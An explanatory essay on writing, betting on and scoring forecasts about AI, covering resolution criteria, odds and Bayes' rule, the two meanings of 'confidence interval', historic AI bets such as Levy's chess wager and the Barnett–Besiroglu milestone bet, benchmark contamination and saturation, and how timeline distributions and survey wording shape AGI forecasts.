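# Betting on and scoring forecasts about AI, and the dispute over confidence intervals

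## What makes a forecast about AI possible to score

People who build, study or regulate artificial intelligence (AI) make claims about when it will match people across most intellectual tasks, which jobs it will take over, and how likely it is to cause a catastrophe. Forecasters try to make such claims checkable by giving a probability for an event, giving a range for an unknown quantity such as a year or a headcount, or betting money. Once the outcome is known, anyone can compare it with the forecast and calculate a score. Some well-known writers on AI decline to give numbers or ranges, for reasons that other forecasters reject.

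Most claims about AI cannot earn a score in the words that people first choose for them, so the work starts with the wording.

### From a vague claim to a question with an answer

The claim "AI agents will transform work soon" cannot be scored, because "transform" has no threshold and "soon" has no date. AI agents are programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. If call centres use them heavily in 2028 while hospitals and building sites hardly use them, the person who made the claim could say it came true and a sceptic could say it did not, and neither would be misreading it.

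This invented version can be scored: "There is a 20% chance that the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' estimate for May 2028 will put the number of customer service representatives in the United States below 2 million." It replaces "work" with one occupation, "transform" with a headcount and "soon" with a month, and an agency with no stake in the argument supplies the answer. But the new claim is much narrower. The headcount could fall because of a recession or because companies move their call centres abroad, and AI agents could change the job a great deal while the headcount holds steady, so a forecaster who cares about the wide claim needs several narrow questions.

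Jotto999 (2022), in *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records*, criticised the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky for implying that he had a forecasting track record, and set out four requirements for one. The forecaster must fix each forecast in advance, word it clearly enough that people will agree on whether the event happened, attach a number to it, and make enough forecasts to rule out luck and cherry-picking. Jotto999's example of failure is a financial pundit who keeps warning of trouble in the markets, adds that nobody can predict recessions, and takes credit after every sell-off. The pundit can't be proved wrong because the warnings give no date, size of fall or probability.

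Forecasts about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks, need carefully defined terms too. Jotto999 had heard several people say that everyone will know AGI when it comes, and thought them badly overconfident. Even the AGI question on Metaculus, a forecasting website, had ambiguities serious enough that it might never have reached an answer.

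Judging a forecaster's accuracy requires many forecasts. Suppose a forecaster gives 70% to each of ten unrelated events, and 70% is exactly right. Five or fewer of them will happen about 15% of the time, so a poor-looking result proves little. With a hundred such events, the chance that fifty or fewer happen is below 1 in 10,000. Forecasts about AI rarely provide such strong evidence, because many of them depend on the same few developments. One unexpectedly capable model can settle a dozen questions in the same direction, and together they then provide little more evidence than a single question would.

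### Probabilities, odds and ranges

The 20% in the example is a probability forecast. Bettors more often talk in odds, the ratio of the probability that an event happens to the probability that it does not. Writing p for the probability:

odds = p / (1 − p), and p = odds / (1 + odds)

A probability of 20% gives odds of 0.2 / 0.8, or 1 to 4. A probability of 50% gives 1 to 1 ("even odds"), and 90% gives 9 to 1. Bookmakers often reverse the ratio and quote odds against the event, so it helps to check which order a source uses.

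For a quantity, a forecaster can give a median and an interval. The forecaster thinks the outcome is equally likely to fall above or below the median. An interval is a range with a stated probability of containing the true value. For the headcount in May 2028, the same forecaster might give a median of 2.3 million and an 80% interval from 1.8 to 2.7 million, which leaves a 10% chance of a count below the range and 10% above it. These numbers must be consistent with the forecaster's earlier 20% probability of a count below 2 million, and they are, because 2 million lies between the bottom of the interval (10% below) and the median (50% below).

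Calibration is the match between the probabilities a forecaster states and how often the events happen. *Wanna Bet?* (Otto and Lee, 2026) gives the usual example: rain should fall on roughly 30% of the days for which a weather forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain. Similarly, about 90% of outcomes should land inside a forecaster's 90% intervals, and if all of them do, the intervals are too wide. People tend to make their intervals too narrow. On the practice exercises that Otto and Lee recommend, most people score two or three out of ten on the first try. Otto, a retired government statistician, averages 70% after practice.

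### Two meanings of "confidence interval"

Otto and Lee, writing in the American Statistical Association's magazine, use "confidence interval" for a personal range that widens as someone becomes less sure. Forecasters use the phrase the same way. But in the phrase's older technical meaning, which comes from the statistician Jerzy Neyman, the percentage does not describe anyone's belief.

Suppose a statistician surveys a random sample of employers to estimate how many customer service representatives work in the United States today. The true number is fixed, but the interval the statistician calculates depends on which employers are sampled. A 95% confidence procedure produces intervals that would contain the true number in 95% of repeated samples. The 95% describes the procedure, and any particular interval, say 2.4 to 2.6 million, either contains the true number or does not. Lee (2026),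 in *Confidence as Forecast*, explains that Neyman refused to give that single interval any probability other than 0 or 1. Neyman advised the statistician to state that the interval covers the true value, a statement that would be wrong no more than 5% of the time in the long run.

Someone who puts 80% on a range for May 2028 has no such procedure, because nobody can rerun the years until then and count how often the range contains the outcome. The 80% is a degree of belief about one outcome, the kind of number Neyman declined to give. Statisticians call such a range a credible interval when the unknown is a fixed quantity, such as the number of representatives today, and a prediction interval when it is a future observation, such as the estimate for May 2028.

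Lee thinks the two meanings are closer than they look. Lee imagines a statistician who must state the probability that one particular 95% interval covers the truth, and who is scored with a proper scoring rule, under which forecasters expect the best score by reporting what they believe. If the statistician has no further information bearing on coverage, the best answer is 95%. Stating that the interval covers the truth amounts to a forecast of 100%, which has a worse expected score. The answer should change if the interval itself provides information about coverage. For example, if the recipe returns the range from minus infinity to infinity, coverage is certain.

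This seems right, and it lets a statistician treat Neyman's interval as a forecast, but it helps less with forecasts about AI. Lee's 95% still comes from a known sampling design, whereas a range for the arrival of AGI usually doesn't. The main check on a forecaster's 80% interval is how often their earlier 80% intervals contained the true answer.

### How evidence changes a probability

The probability that a forecaster holds before a new piece of evidence arrives is the prior. Bayes' rule gives the probability afterwards, and it is simplest in odds:

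new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false.

The forecaster who put 20% on a headcount below 2 million later sees the estimate for May 2027, which shows an unusually large fall. The forecaster judges that a fall this large had a 60% chance of appearing if the count will be below 2 million a year later, and a 20% chance if it will not. The likelihood ratio is 60 / 20, or 3. Multiplying the old odds of 1 to 4 by 3 gives new odds of 3 to 4, which is a probability of 3/7, or about 43%.

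Two mistakes are easy to make here. One is to triple the probability itself, which would give 60%. The other is to consider only how likely the evidence is if the hypothesis is true, and ignore how likely it is if the hypothesis is false. If the forecaster had given a fall of that size a 60% probability in either case, the ratio would have been 1 and the forecast should have stayed at 20%.

### Why people use bets to test belief

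A person risks nothing by merely stating a probability, so a listener may doubt that they mean it. In the 1920s and 1930s, the philosopher Frank Ramsey and the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti tied degrees of belief to the bets that a person would accept. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* describes the standard form of such a bet. The bettor pays q × S, where S is the stake and q is the betting quotient, for a ticket that is worth S if the event happens and nothing if it does not. A bettor who thinks the event has probability p expects to gain p × S − q × S, or (p − q) × S. This is zero when p equals q, so q is the break-even probability of the bet. Someone equally willing to buy or sell a one-dollar ticket at 20 cents therefore believes the event has a 20% probability. Bets can also show that a person's probabilities are inconsistent. Someone who would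 pay 30 cents for a one-dollar ticket on "below 2 million" and 80 cents for one on "not below 2 million" would spend $1.10 on two tickets that together always return $1. Bettors call such a sure loss a Dutch book, a danger that Ramsey mentioned only in passing.

In 1937 de Finetti thought it "trivial and obvious" that betting reveals a person's probability. Berkovitz's *On de Finetti's instrumentalist philosophy of probability* traces how he came to doubt this. Losing £1,000 may hurt more than winning £1,000 pleases, some people do not care much about their bets, and a bettor facing an opponent has reasons to hide what they think. De Finetti later preferred a different way of measuring belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Interpretations of Probability* gives another objection, which is important for AI. The fair price of a bet measures the chance that the event happens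 *and* that the winner gets paid. For a claim nobody can verify, that chance may be far lower than the chance that the claim is true.

AI researchers were betting on their own field by 1968. At a party in Edinburgh that August, David Levy, the Scottish chess champion, beat John McCarthy, a Stanford professor and leading AI researcher, in a friendly game. McCarthy replied that a computer program would be able to beat Levy within ten years. Levy offered to bet £500 against it, and their host, the AI researcher Donald Michie, took half of McCarthy's side (Levy and Newborn, *The Levy Bet*, 1982). Levy earned £895 a year at the time, according to the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of David Levy* (2006). Others joined later, including Seymour Papert, who first offered to bet on five years. Levy turned that down as unfair to Papert. The bets, all made on a handshake, reached a total of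 £1,250. In 1978 Levy beat the program Chess 4.7 in Toronto by 3½ points to 1½, and three of the four losers paid. No program won a match against him until Deep Thought did in 1989, by four games to none.

The bet was a cruder test of belief than it looks. Because the stakes were even, it showed only whether each man thought his chance of winning was above 50%. Levy was "absolutely certain" he would win, but he would have made the same bet if he had been only 60% sure. McCarthy wrote to Levy that he did not mind losing, because he had expected an intelligent program to win and the real progress had come from brute force, meaning programs that examine huge numbers of positions. That may be fair, but the terms did not distinguish between the two kinds of program, and McCarthy's date was wrong by more than a decade.

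The economist Robin Hanson (1990), in *Could Gambling Save Science*, complained that universities reward researchers for telling a good story more than for being right. He wanted to make bets of this kind routine, through markets in which anyone could bet on scientific questions. He had found a precedent from about 1651, when outsider physicians challenged established ones to divide 200 or 500 sick people by lot, treat half each and count the deaths, with each side staking 300 florins. In Hanson's markets, the price serves as a public probability. When a ticket that pays $10 if it rains on Monday sells for $3.20, the market's estimate is 32%. He imagined Alfred Wegener, whose theory of continental drift most geologists of his day dismissed, offering a token bet at odds of 1 to 4. Instead of ignoring or ridiculing him, his opponents would have had to accept a 20% chance that he was right or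 bet money to push the odds down.

Hanson expected the objection that betting works only for clear-cut questions such as horse races. He answered that any way of rewarding researchers needs some judge of quality, and that subjects that are hard to bet on are also hard to peer review. This is a good defence of betting as an alternative to peer review, but vague questions are still hard to settle. Marginal Revolution's *gambling can save science* (2015) reports that economists at the Stockholm School of Economics took up the idea by having traders bet on which psychology papers would fail to replicate, a question that repeating the experiments can answer.

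## Writing a question that both sides will agree was settled

Resolution criteria are the written rules that decide the outcome of a forecasting question. If the rules leave a gap, someone's money or reputation will eventually depend on how people interpret it, so it is best to look for gaps before anyone knows whom they would help.

### The terms, in order

A question writer first has to define the event. FutureSearch's *Write Resolution Criteria That Hold Up* gives the example "Will Waymo expand to London?" For a robotaxi company, "expand" could mean a press release, a testing permit or a paying passenger, and these would come months apart. Bettors can lose money over small differences in wording. On the betting site Polymarket alone, people staked more than $6 million on "AI" being named *Time* magazine's Person of the Year for 2025, and lost when the magazine chose the "Architects of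 AI", according to 404 Media's *Architects of AI Wins Time Person of the Year*. Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* recommend asking whether a genuine clairvoyant could tell you definitively if the event happened, a test they credit to the psychologist Philip Tetlock. "Will an AI exhibit a goal not supplied by its human creators?" fails this test because nobody has settled how to tell such a goal from one the creators did supply.

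The deadline comes next, written as a full date with a time zone. "By 2025" can mean the start or the end of the year, and Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* had to be retitled for that reason.

A question should also name the source that will supply the answer, and a second source in case the first one fails. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write 1,499 questions and screen them for ambiguity. An expert who checked 100 of them voided three, all for missing data. A US government shutdown had halted data collection for one, and the permitted sources did not publish the figures for the other two.

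The terms should also specify which version of a figure counts. In *Mantic Monday*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander describes how the betting site Kalshi paid out on preliminary viewing figures for the Oscars, which the *New York Times* replaced with higher ones the next day. If no published figure can decide the question, both sides should name a judge with no stake in the outcome and agree to accept the ruling.

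The next step is to go through the edge cases. Polymarket had defined an invasion of Venezuela as an offensive intended to establish control over territory. In January 2026 US forces bombed the country and captured its president, and Polymarket ruled that this was not an invasion, which infuriated people who had bet that one would happen. Nobody can foresee every case, so it helps to add a sentence stating the question's purpose. *Systematizing Epistemics* recommends that judges follow a question's intent when its wording is ambiguous.

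The terms should list the conditions that void the question and return the stakes. This clause matters because Metaculus has historically annulled about 8% of its questions, according to Bosse and colleagues. Both sides should also agree on who may concede early, how much that person pays, and whether the payment is final.

For the earlier forecast about customer service representatives, the terms might read:

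> The event happens if the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' first published estimate for May 2028 puts the number of US customer service representatives below 2,000,000. Later revisions do not count, and the cause of a fall does not matter. If the Bureau publishes no estimate by 31 December 2029 (US Eastern time), or changes its definition of the occupation, the judge looks for a comparable figure and voids the bet if there is none. The purpose is to learn whether employment in this job shrinks sharply. Either side may concede at any time by paying in full, and the payment is final.

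### Ruling on invented outcomes first

Before agreeing to the terms, both sides should make up five or ten awkward outcomes, separately write down how they would rule on each, and compare answers. For example, the count might fall to 1.9 million after the Bureau moves 300,000 people who supervise AI agents into a new occupation, or during a deep recession in which AI plays no visible part. Under the terms above, the judge decides the first case and the second counts as a yes. A bettor who would feel cheated by the second ruling wants a different question, and it is much better to find that out before agreeing to the bet.

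A $100 bet on image generators had problems that such a rehearsal might have caught. In June 2022 Alexander bet a commenter called Vitor that by June 2025 an AI would draw at least three of five described scenes correctly "in every particular", with ten attempts at each. One scene was a farmer in a cathedral holding a red basketball. The writer Gwern would judge any dispute. Three months later, in Astral Codex Ten's *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*, Alexander claimed victory based on pictures from Google's Imagen. Imagen would not draw people, so he had replaced them with robots. Readers protested, and graders at the data-labelling company Surge AI accepted only one of the three scenes he claimed. In the farmer scene, the robot did not look much like a farmer and the ball looked more orange than red.

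In June 2025, at the end of the bet's full term, OpenAI's GPT-4o got all five scenes right. Gwern ruled for Alexander, accepting the ball as red because the whole picture had a yellow tint (Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* has the pictures). If the two bettors had ruled on a few imaginary pictures in 2022, they would probably have noticed the question of whether an orange ball counts as red, and perhaps the problem with the robots too.

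### The Barnett–Besiroglu bet

In April 2022 Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu, in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, offered to bet up to $1,000 against people who expected AGI soon. They listed seven milestones and bet that no more than one would happen by the deadline. One version of the bet was at even odds with a deadline of 1 January 2026, and the other was at 3 to 1 in their favour with a deadline of 1 January 2030.

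Each milestone came with its own resolution criteria, including a public document for every benchmark score and a ban on results from models trained on the test questions. By the standards of most arguments about AI this was careful work. Barnett nevertheless wrote a retrospective in which he found fault with almost every milestone:

| Milestone | Barnett's later view |
|---|---|
| Over 80% on every task in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects | Guessing scores 25%, and the trend pointed above 90% within a few years |
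| One training run that uses over 10^30 operations, or hardware that would cost $1 billion from cloud vendors | Computing power was doubling every six months, and 3.5 more years of that would be enough |
| Over 90% on MATH, a set of competition problems, with no calculator | About 80% of the problems need only routine substitution |
| Over 80% on APPS's competition-level programming problems, first try | Wrong programs could pass all the tests |
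| Gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad | He had relied on an account that may have exaggerated the difficulty |
| A robot that reliably unloads a dishwasher and stacks the dishes at near-human speed | Probably still a sound choice |
| Tesla's self-driving system makes under one major mistake per 100,000 miles | Most people drive much further than that in a lifetime, and he had not worked out what human-level driving meant |

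He had trusted descriptions of MATH as very hard and downloaded the problems only after Google's Minerva model scored over 50% on them. The earlier record of 6.9% came from a small, old model, so it was always weak evidence of what AI could do.

The two-or-more rule added to the trouble. If each of seven independent milestones has a 25% chance, the chance of at least two is about 56%, so betting against that at even odds is a bad bet. AI milestones tend to arrive together, which lowers the figure (to 25% if either all seven happen or none do), but a bettor who finds each milestone unlikely can easily overlook how likely it is that at least two will happen.

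Two people took the bet. Tomás B. put $500 against $500 on the 2026 version, and Nathan Helm-Burger put $1,500 against $500 on the 2030 version. Another person considering the bet wanted to void it if the major laboratories deliberately slowed down. A reader then asked whether OpenAI had already done so by testing GPT-4 for months before its release. The proposer was not sure, which shows that a void clause needs to be defined as carefully as the event itself.

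Barnett conceded on 16 March 2023, two days after GPT-4's release, although he had not strictly lost. GPT-4 averaged 86.4% on MMLU, but he doubted that it had passed 80% on all 57 tasks. When a reader pointed to a planned £900 million British supercomputer, he replied that the $1 billion had to be spent on one training run. He conceded because he thought he would very probably lose in the end, a win would probably rest on a technicality, and he did not look forward to years of people declaring victory early. He conceded only for himself. Besiroglu conceded on 23 December 2023, in a one-line update without giving a reason, and both men paid. One winner accepted the money but reserved the option to return it if events unexpectedly went the other way, so a concession rule should settle whether payment is final.

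### Did the offer contradict the claim it answered?

Barnett and Besiroglu were replying to a post whose author thought there was a more than 30% chance that AI would become extremely dangerous within three to seven years. They called this "strongly overstated". Several readers objected that someone could hold that view and still sensibly refuse the bet.

The arithmetic supports them. Let p be Helm-Burger's probability that two or more milestones happen by 2030. His expected gain in dollars was

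500p − 1,500(1 − p)

which is zero at p = 0.75. He needed to be more than 75% sure to profit on average, and Tomás B., at even odds, more than 50% sure. A person who gave 30% to dangerous AI and 60% to two milestones by 2030 would be right to turn the 3-to-1 offer down.

Barnett answered that the milestones fell well short of AGI, so anyone who gave AGI 30% should give them far more, and that the 2026 bet was at even odds anyway. But the other bet is only worth taking if the milestones have at least a 75% chance. Even if dangerous AI were certain to bring two milestones with it, someone who gave it 30% would need to give two milestones a 64% chance in the worlds without it, because 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.64 is about 0.75. Nothing in the post implied a chance that high. For the 2026 bet, the required chance in those worlds is only 29%, which makes it the better challenge. Even 29% is too low, because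 it assumes the full 30% applies before the deadline, and most of the three to seven years fell after it.

The objection seems right, at least against the 3-to-1 offer. Those terms showed only that Barnett and Besiroglu thought the chance of two milestones by 2030 was below 75%. Barnett expected to lose that bet, but took it because the odds still gave him a positive expected gain. After Minerva, he put his chances of winning at 50% for the 2026 bet and 25% for the 2030 bet, which reduced his expected gain on each to zero.

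### How questions about AI go wrong

Bettors like benchmarks because they produce a number, but the number may not measure what it used to. Test questions and answers spread online and end up in training data. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that every leading model OpenAI tested could reproduce, for some tasks, either the official fix or exact details of the problem. OpenAI also audited 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, all of which an earlier model had failed to solve consistently, and found that flaws made 59.4% of the audited problems extremely difficult or impossible. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. A bet on a score of 90% would therefore have favoured models that had seen the answers.

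Barnett and Besiroglu's ban on such models was sensible but hard to enforce. When a reader later posted evidence that MATH had leaked, another replied that the study had changed the numbers in the problems, which can make them harder for anybody. The terms didn't name anyone to settle such a dispute. MMLU had a different defect. In *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) found errors in 57% of the virology questions they analysed, against an estimated 6.49% across the whole exam. A model with perfect knowledge of virology might therefore have missed the 80% mark on that task.

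Benchmarks also saturate, which means the top models all score so near the maximum that the scores no longer separate them. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) found this in nearly half of 60 language benchmarks, more often in older ones. Keeping the test data private did not seem to help, but this evidence is weak because only four of the 60 were private. Saturation doesn't affect a bet on whether some model will pass 80%, but it can ruin a bet on which company will lead in five years. Developers may also stop publishing scores, as OpenAI has done for SWE-bench Verified. *Best practices for question writing* describes a related problem with a yearly competition for programs that play Angry Birds, which interested so few people that a forecast of superhuman play depended mostly on whether anyone would try to achieve it.

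Private systems make it hard to agree on when a capability was reached. Google had announced Imagen a month before Alexander made his bet, but he needed three months to persuade someone there to run his prompts. He concluded that AI had probably reached the required level before the bet began. The graders' verdict undercut that example, but GPT-4's months of private testing show that the problem is real. The terms should specify whether a capability counts when it exists, when its developer announces it, or when outsiders can check it. Requiring a public document, as Barnett and Besiroglu did, avoids most disputes, but the question then becomes one about publication.

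The hardest failure to prevent is choosing a measurable proxy that misses what matters. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus accepted that Alexander had won, but in *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap* he denied that five scenes published three years earlier could show that AI had mastered compositionality, the ability to build a whole correctly from its parts. He asked GPT-4o for a stage with five figures, including a three-headed bear and a doctor carrying a bicycle with no wheels, and it failed four times in a row. These failures show that the skill had limits, but they are poor evidence that the model had memorised Alexander's scenes. Marcus's request was harder, and he reports that GPT-4o succeeded with a new scene much closer to Alexander's, in which a nightclubbing scientist balances a basketball on a frisbee. A judge who wrote new prompts on the day, at a difficulty fixed in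 advance, would have removed most of the doubt.

### A precise proxy or a relevant threshold

Some of Barnett's milestones were too easy to signal AGI. Others were too demanding, since, as critics pointed out, an AI could take over the world without being able to wash dishes. Barnett says that over the two years to early 2023, his median date for AI that scores very highly on college exams moved from about 2030 to 2025. His median for AI that radically transforms human life moved from about 2070 to 2047, still more than twenty years away.

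The philosopher Toby Ord prefers to forecast the second kind of event, even though it is vague. His threshold is AI capable of changing civilisation, such as AI that could take over from humanity if its goals were wrong, or that has made half of all people permanently unemployable, or that has doubled the global rate of technological progress. He wants to know the date by which work on AI must produce results. If he instead forecast when AI could replace 99% of today's fully remote jobs, he would need a second forecast of how that date relates to the one he cares about. He would also have trouble with the last 1%, which might include jobs that people reserve for humans for legal or personal reasons.

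A commenter objected that Ord's examples differ greatly from one another and that each is vague. People could argue for years about whether AI was able to take over, as they already do about whether AGI has arrived, and it is unclear how "permanently unemployable" differs from unemployed. Ord had compared AGI to a cloud on a mountain, which is easy to see from a distance but hard to locate once hikers are in the mist, and the commenter expected his milestones to be just as hard to pinpoint up close. Ord agreed that they were vague and that one could be reached without the others, but he knew of no precise definition that would serve the same purpose.

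Ord's argument is stronger for planning, since someone choosing a career never has to prove to an opponent that the threshold has been crossed. But his threshold would leave two bettors arguing over whether it had been crossed when the bet came due. They need several narrow questions instead, as the claim about AI agents and work did. For "Will the US decline as a world power?", Metaculus suggests asking, among other things, whether the country will lose first place in the International Monetary Fund's GDP rankings before 2050. Bettors should also discuss beforehand how much each answer would change their minds about the wider claim.

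## Choosing between a probability, an interval and a full distribution

A single probability is enough for an event that either happens or does not. A bettor can set a price knowing only that the forecaster gave 20% to a headcount below 2 million in May 2028. Questions that begin "how many" or "when" have too many possible answers for a single probability, so they usually call for an interval. Qin and Andriushchenko (2026), in *QuantSightBench*, recommend intervals for quantities because a best guess alone doesn't show how far wrong it might be, and a full distribution is harder to obtain and evaluate. They asked 11 AI models for 90% intervals on 1,000 questions, such as the size of the 2025 silver shortage. The best model's intervals contained the answer only 79.1% of the time.

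A full distribution spreads 100% of the probability over every possible answer. It is most useful for dates, because people need forecasts over different periods. A minister may ask about the next four years and a student choosing a PhD about the next fifteen, and both can get their answer from the same distribution. Forecasts of dates are also lopsided, since an event can't happen before today but could happen centuries from now or never.

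### Building a distribution from percentiles

The 10th percentile of a date forecast is the year by which the forecaster gives the event a 10% chance of having happened. The 50th percentile is the median, and the span from the 10th to the 90th is an 80% interval.

Suppose the same forecaster wants to predict the first year in which the May estimate of customer service representatives falls below 1 million. It is best to start with the probability of "never", because people easily forget it once they begin thinking about years. The number of representatives might fall to 1.3 million and stay there, so the forecaster reserves 15% for "never". The forecaster then considers a fast future, in which AI agents soon take most calls and employers stop hiring, and sets the 10th percentile at 2032. Finally, the forecaster sets the median at 2045.

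The forecaster gives only an 85% chance that the fall ever happens, so the 90th percentile is "never" rather than a year. The forecaster can still put the 80th percentile at 2090. The whole forecast is now 10% by 2032, 40% between 2032 and 2045, 30% between 2045 and 2090, 5% after 2090 and 15% never.

Forecasters often mistakenly consider only the futures in which the event happens. If a forecaster gives the event an 85% chance of ever happening, and 2045 is their median year only among the futures where it does, their probability that it happens by 2045 is 0.85 × 50%, or 42.5%, and their true median is later.

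Surveys that ask for dates should also let respondents answer "never". In 2012 and 2013, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked four groups of experts for the years by which they thought high-level machine intelligence had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing (*Future progress in artificial intelligence*, 2025). Respondents could pick any year up to 5000 or tick "never". For the 50% year, the median answer was 2040 but the mean was 2081, because a few very late dates raised the mean. A mean of years can't include answers of "never", but a median can count them as later than any year.

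The last step is to check each percentile against a bet. For a 10th percentile of 2032, the forecaster imagines two tickets. The first pays $100 if the count falls below 1 million by 2032, and the second pays $100 if the forecaster draws the only red ball from a bag of ten. Both must pay on the same day, or the forecaster may prefer the second ticket because the money comes sooner. If the forecaster prefers the first ticket, they think a fall by 2032 is more than 10% likely, so the 10th percentile should move to an earlier year; if they prefer the second, the percentile should move to a later year. The same test works for the median with a coin toss, and for the 80th percentile with eight red balls in the bag of ten.

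### What one named year leaves out

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, led the work on *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025 in which AI overtakes human researchers during 2027. Many people took it as a firm prediction for that year. Toby Ord, whose preference for vague but important thresholds came up earlier, described Kokotajlo's distribution in an essay in 2026. It is for AI that at least matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks:

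| Feature of the distribution | Year |
|---|---|
| 10th percentile | 2027 |
| Mode (the single most likely year) | 2028, with a 27% chance of arrival by then |
| Median | 2030 |
| 90th percentile | Some time after 2050 |

Kokotajlo could honestly have named 2028 or 2030, but either would have misled people. He thought that AI of this kind would probably not arrive by 2028. Someone who hears "2030" will probably picture 2029 to 2031, but Kokotajlo gave a 10% chance that it would take more than about 25 years. Ord also divided the distribution into US presidential terms, which gave 28% to the current term, 35% to the next, 13% to the one after and 24% to everything later. Under this distribution, a government that planned only for the most likely term would have a 65% chance of planning for the wrong one.

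Mixing up the mode and the median can also make a forecaster seem to have changed his mind when he hasn't. A reader who saw "2028" one month and "2030" the next might conclude that Kokotajlo had pushed his forecast back by two years, when both numbers come from the same distribution. His group, the AI Futures Project, complained in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that newspapers had made this kind of comparison, between its old modal year and newer figures that were not modes. Some of the delay the newspapers reported was real, because Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2028 to the end of 2030 in nine months.

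### Ord's case for broad timelines

A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach some stated level of ability or effect. Ord thinks that most people should have broad timelines rather than short or long ones. Well-informed people have disagreed for years, and anyone with a narrow range has to assume that hardly any of them see the matter more clearly. Many of those people also have broad distributions. Ord compared 2023 forecasts by Kokotajlo, Ajeya Cotra and Ege Erdil of when AI could replace 99% of fully remote jobs. The three curves overlapped a good deal, although Cotra and Erdil had later medians than Kokotajlo.

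Ord's median for transformative AI is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years away. He uses the distribution to make plans. For example, a book takes about five years to have an effect, and he thinks there is about a 1 in 5 chance that transformative AI will arrive sooner. So the risk of being too late lowers a book's expected value by only about 20%.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, agreed with much of this but thought that most people should still concentrate on short timelines. He put the probability that AI research will be fully automated at 25% within two and a half years and 50% within five. In his view, early arrival is more dangerous, fewer people are working on the problem now, and work aimed at an early date usually stays useful if AI comes late, while work aimed at a late date is less likely to be useful if AI comes early. Another commenter doubted Ord's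 claim that people in the field already hedge strongly against early arrival, because the commenter had seen almost no research reports that ask how problems other than alignment would be solved in time.

This is mostly a disagreement about the value of work, and a distribution alone can't settle it. Suppose someone gives early arrival a 25% probability and thinks an hour of work does four times as much good if AI comes early as it does if AI comes late. Work that helps only if AI comes early then has an expected value of 0.25 × 4 = 1 per hour, and work that helps only if AI comes late has an expected value of 0.75 × 1 = 0.75. The early case deserves more attention even though it is only a third as likely. Ord accepts that such weights matter, but he thinks the large payoff from founding a field or an organisation sometimes outweighs them.

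A broad distribution still commits the forecaster to a view about the near term. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), a November forecast that Kokotajlo co-wrote, gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Ord's distribution from earlier in the year gives transformative AI less than a 10% chance of arriving in roughly the same period. The two events are defined differently, but that difference is far too small to explain the whole gap. Ord could still be badly wrong about the next two years, even though his interval covers nearly every date that anyone proposes.

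### How narrow people make their intervals

In late 2024 the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini asked readers of his website for 90% intervals on 30 questions about AI in 2027 and 2030. One question was about the percentage of other participants that the best AI system would beat in a well-known programming contest. Readers who were unsure could have answered "0 to 100", but Carlini (2025) found that the intervals were so narrow and so far apart that no value could fall inside more than half of them.

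Carlini could tell before 2027 that these readers were overconfident. An unusual year could make many well-calibrated forecasters miss on one question, but at least half of these readers would miss whatever happened. He saw the same overconfidence on the other questions, both among readers who expected AGI soon and among those who thought AI was a fad. Some were 90% sure that the most valuable AI laboratory would be worth between $300 billion and $500 billion. Carlini liked one reader's much wider range of $2 billion to $20 trillion.

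Some readers misjudged what current models could do. They put the top of their range for the programming contest below 50%, although Carlini thought that OpenAI's o1 model could probably already beat half the field in some contest. It would have helped them to look up the current figure first, and to compare their interval with a draw from the bag of balls, this time with nine red balls out of ten. Anyone who would rather bet on drawing red than on their own 90% interval has made the interval too narrow.

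### Asking for a year and asking for a probability

A forecaster should give the same distribution whether asked for the year by which an event reaches a given probability or for the probability of the event by a given year. If 2045 is the year by which an event is 50% likely, then the probability of the event by 2045 is 50%. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reports a 2016 survey of AI researchers, describes the two ways of asking as logically equivalent but shows that respondents did not treat them that way.

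The effect was large when Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. One question was when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. A random half of the researchers gave the number of years until the chance reached 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half gave the chance within 10, 20 and 40 years. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, published the median raw answers:

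| Asked for a time | Median answer | Asked for a probability | Median answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance | 5 years | Within 10 years | 10% |
| 50% chance | 20 years | Within 20 years | 30% |
| 90% chance | 50 years | Within 40 years | 50% |

The researchers who named a time put the 50% point at 20 years, while those who named a probability gave 30% for the same period. After fitting curves to the answers, Grace and colleagues got a 50% point 17 years away from one half and 34 years away from the other. They did not know which way of asking was more accurate, so they gave both equal weight. The wording of the event mattered even more. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047 when the question was about all tasks, but not until 2116 when it was about all occupations, although the two sound nearly the same. Wording may not explain the whole gap, because researchers asked about all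 occupations had to consider several specific jobs first. A review, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), still lists framing among the weaknesses of expert surveys.

Forecasters can check their own estimates for this effect. After choosing 2045 as a median, a forecaster can come back the next day and estimate the probability of the event by 2045. If the answer is 30%, instead of the 50% that a median implies, at least one of the two estimates is wrong. There is no good evidence on which to trust, so it makes sense to revisit the reasons for each and settle on numbers that agree.

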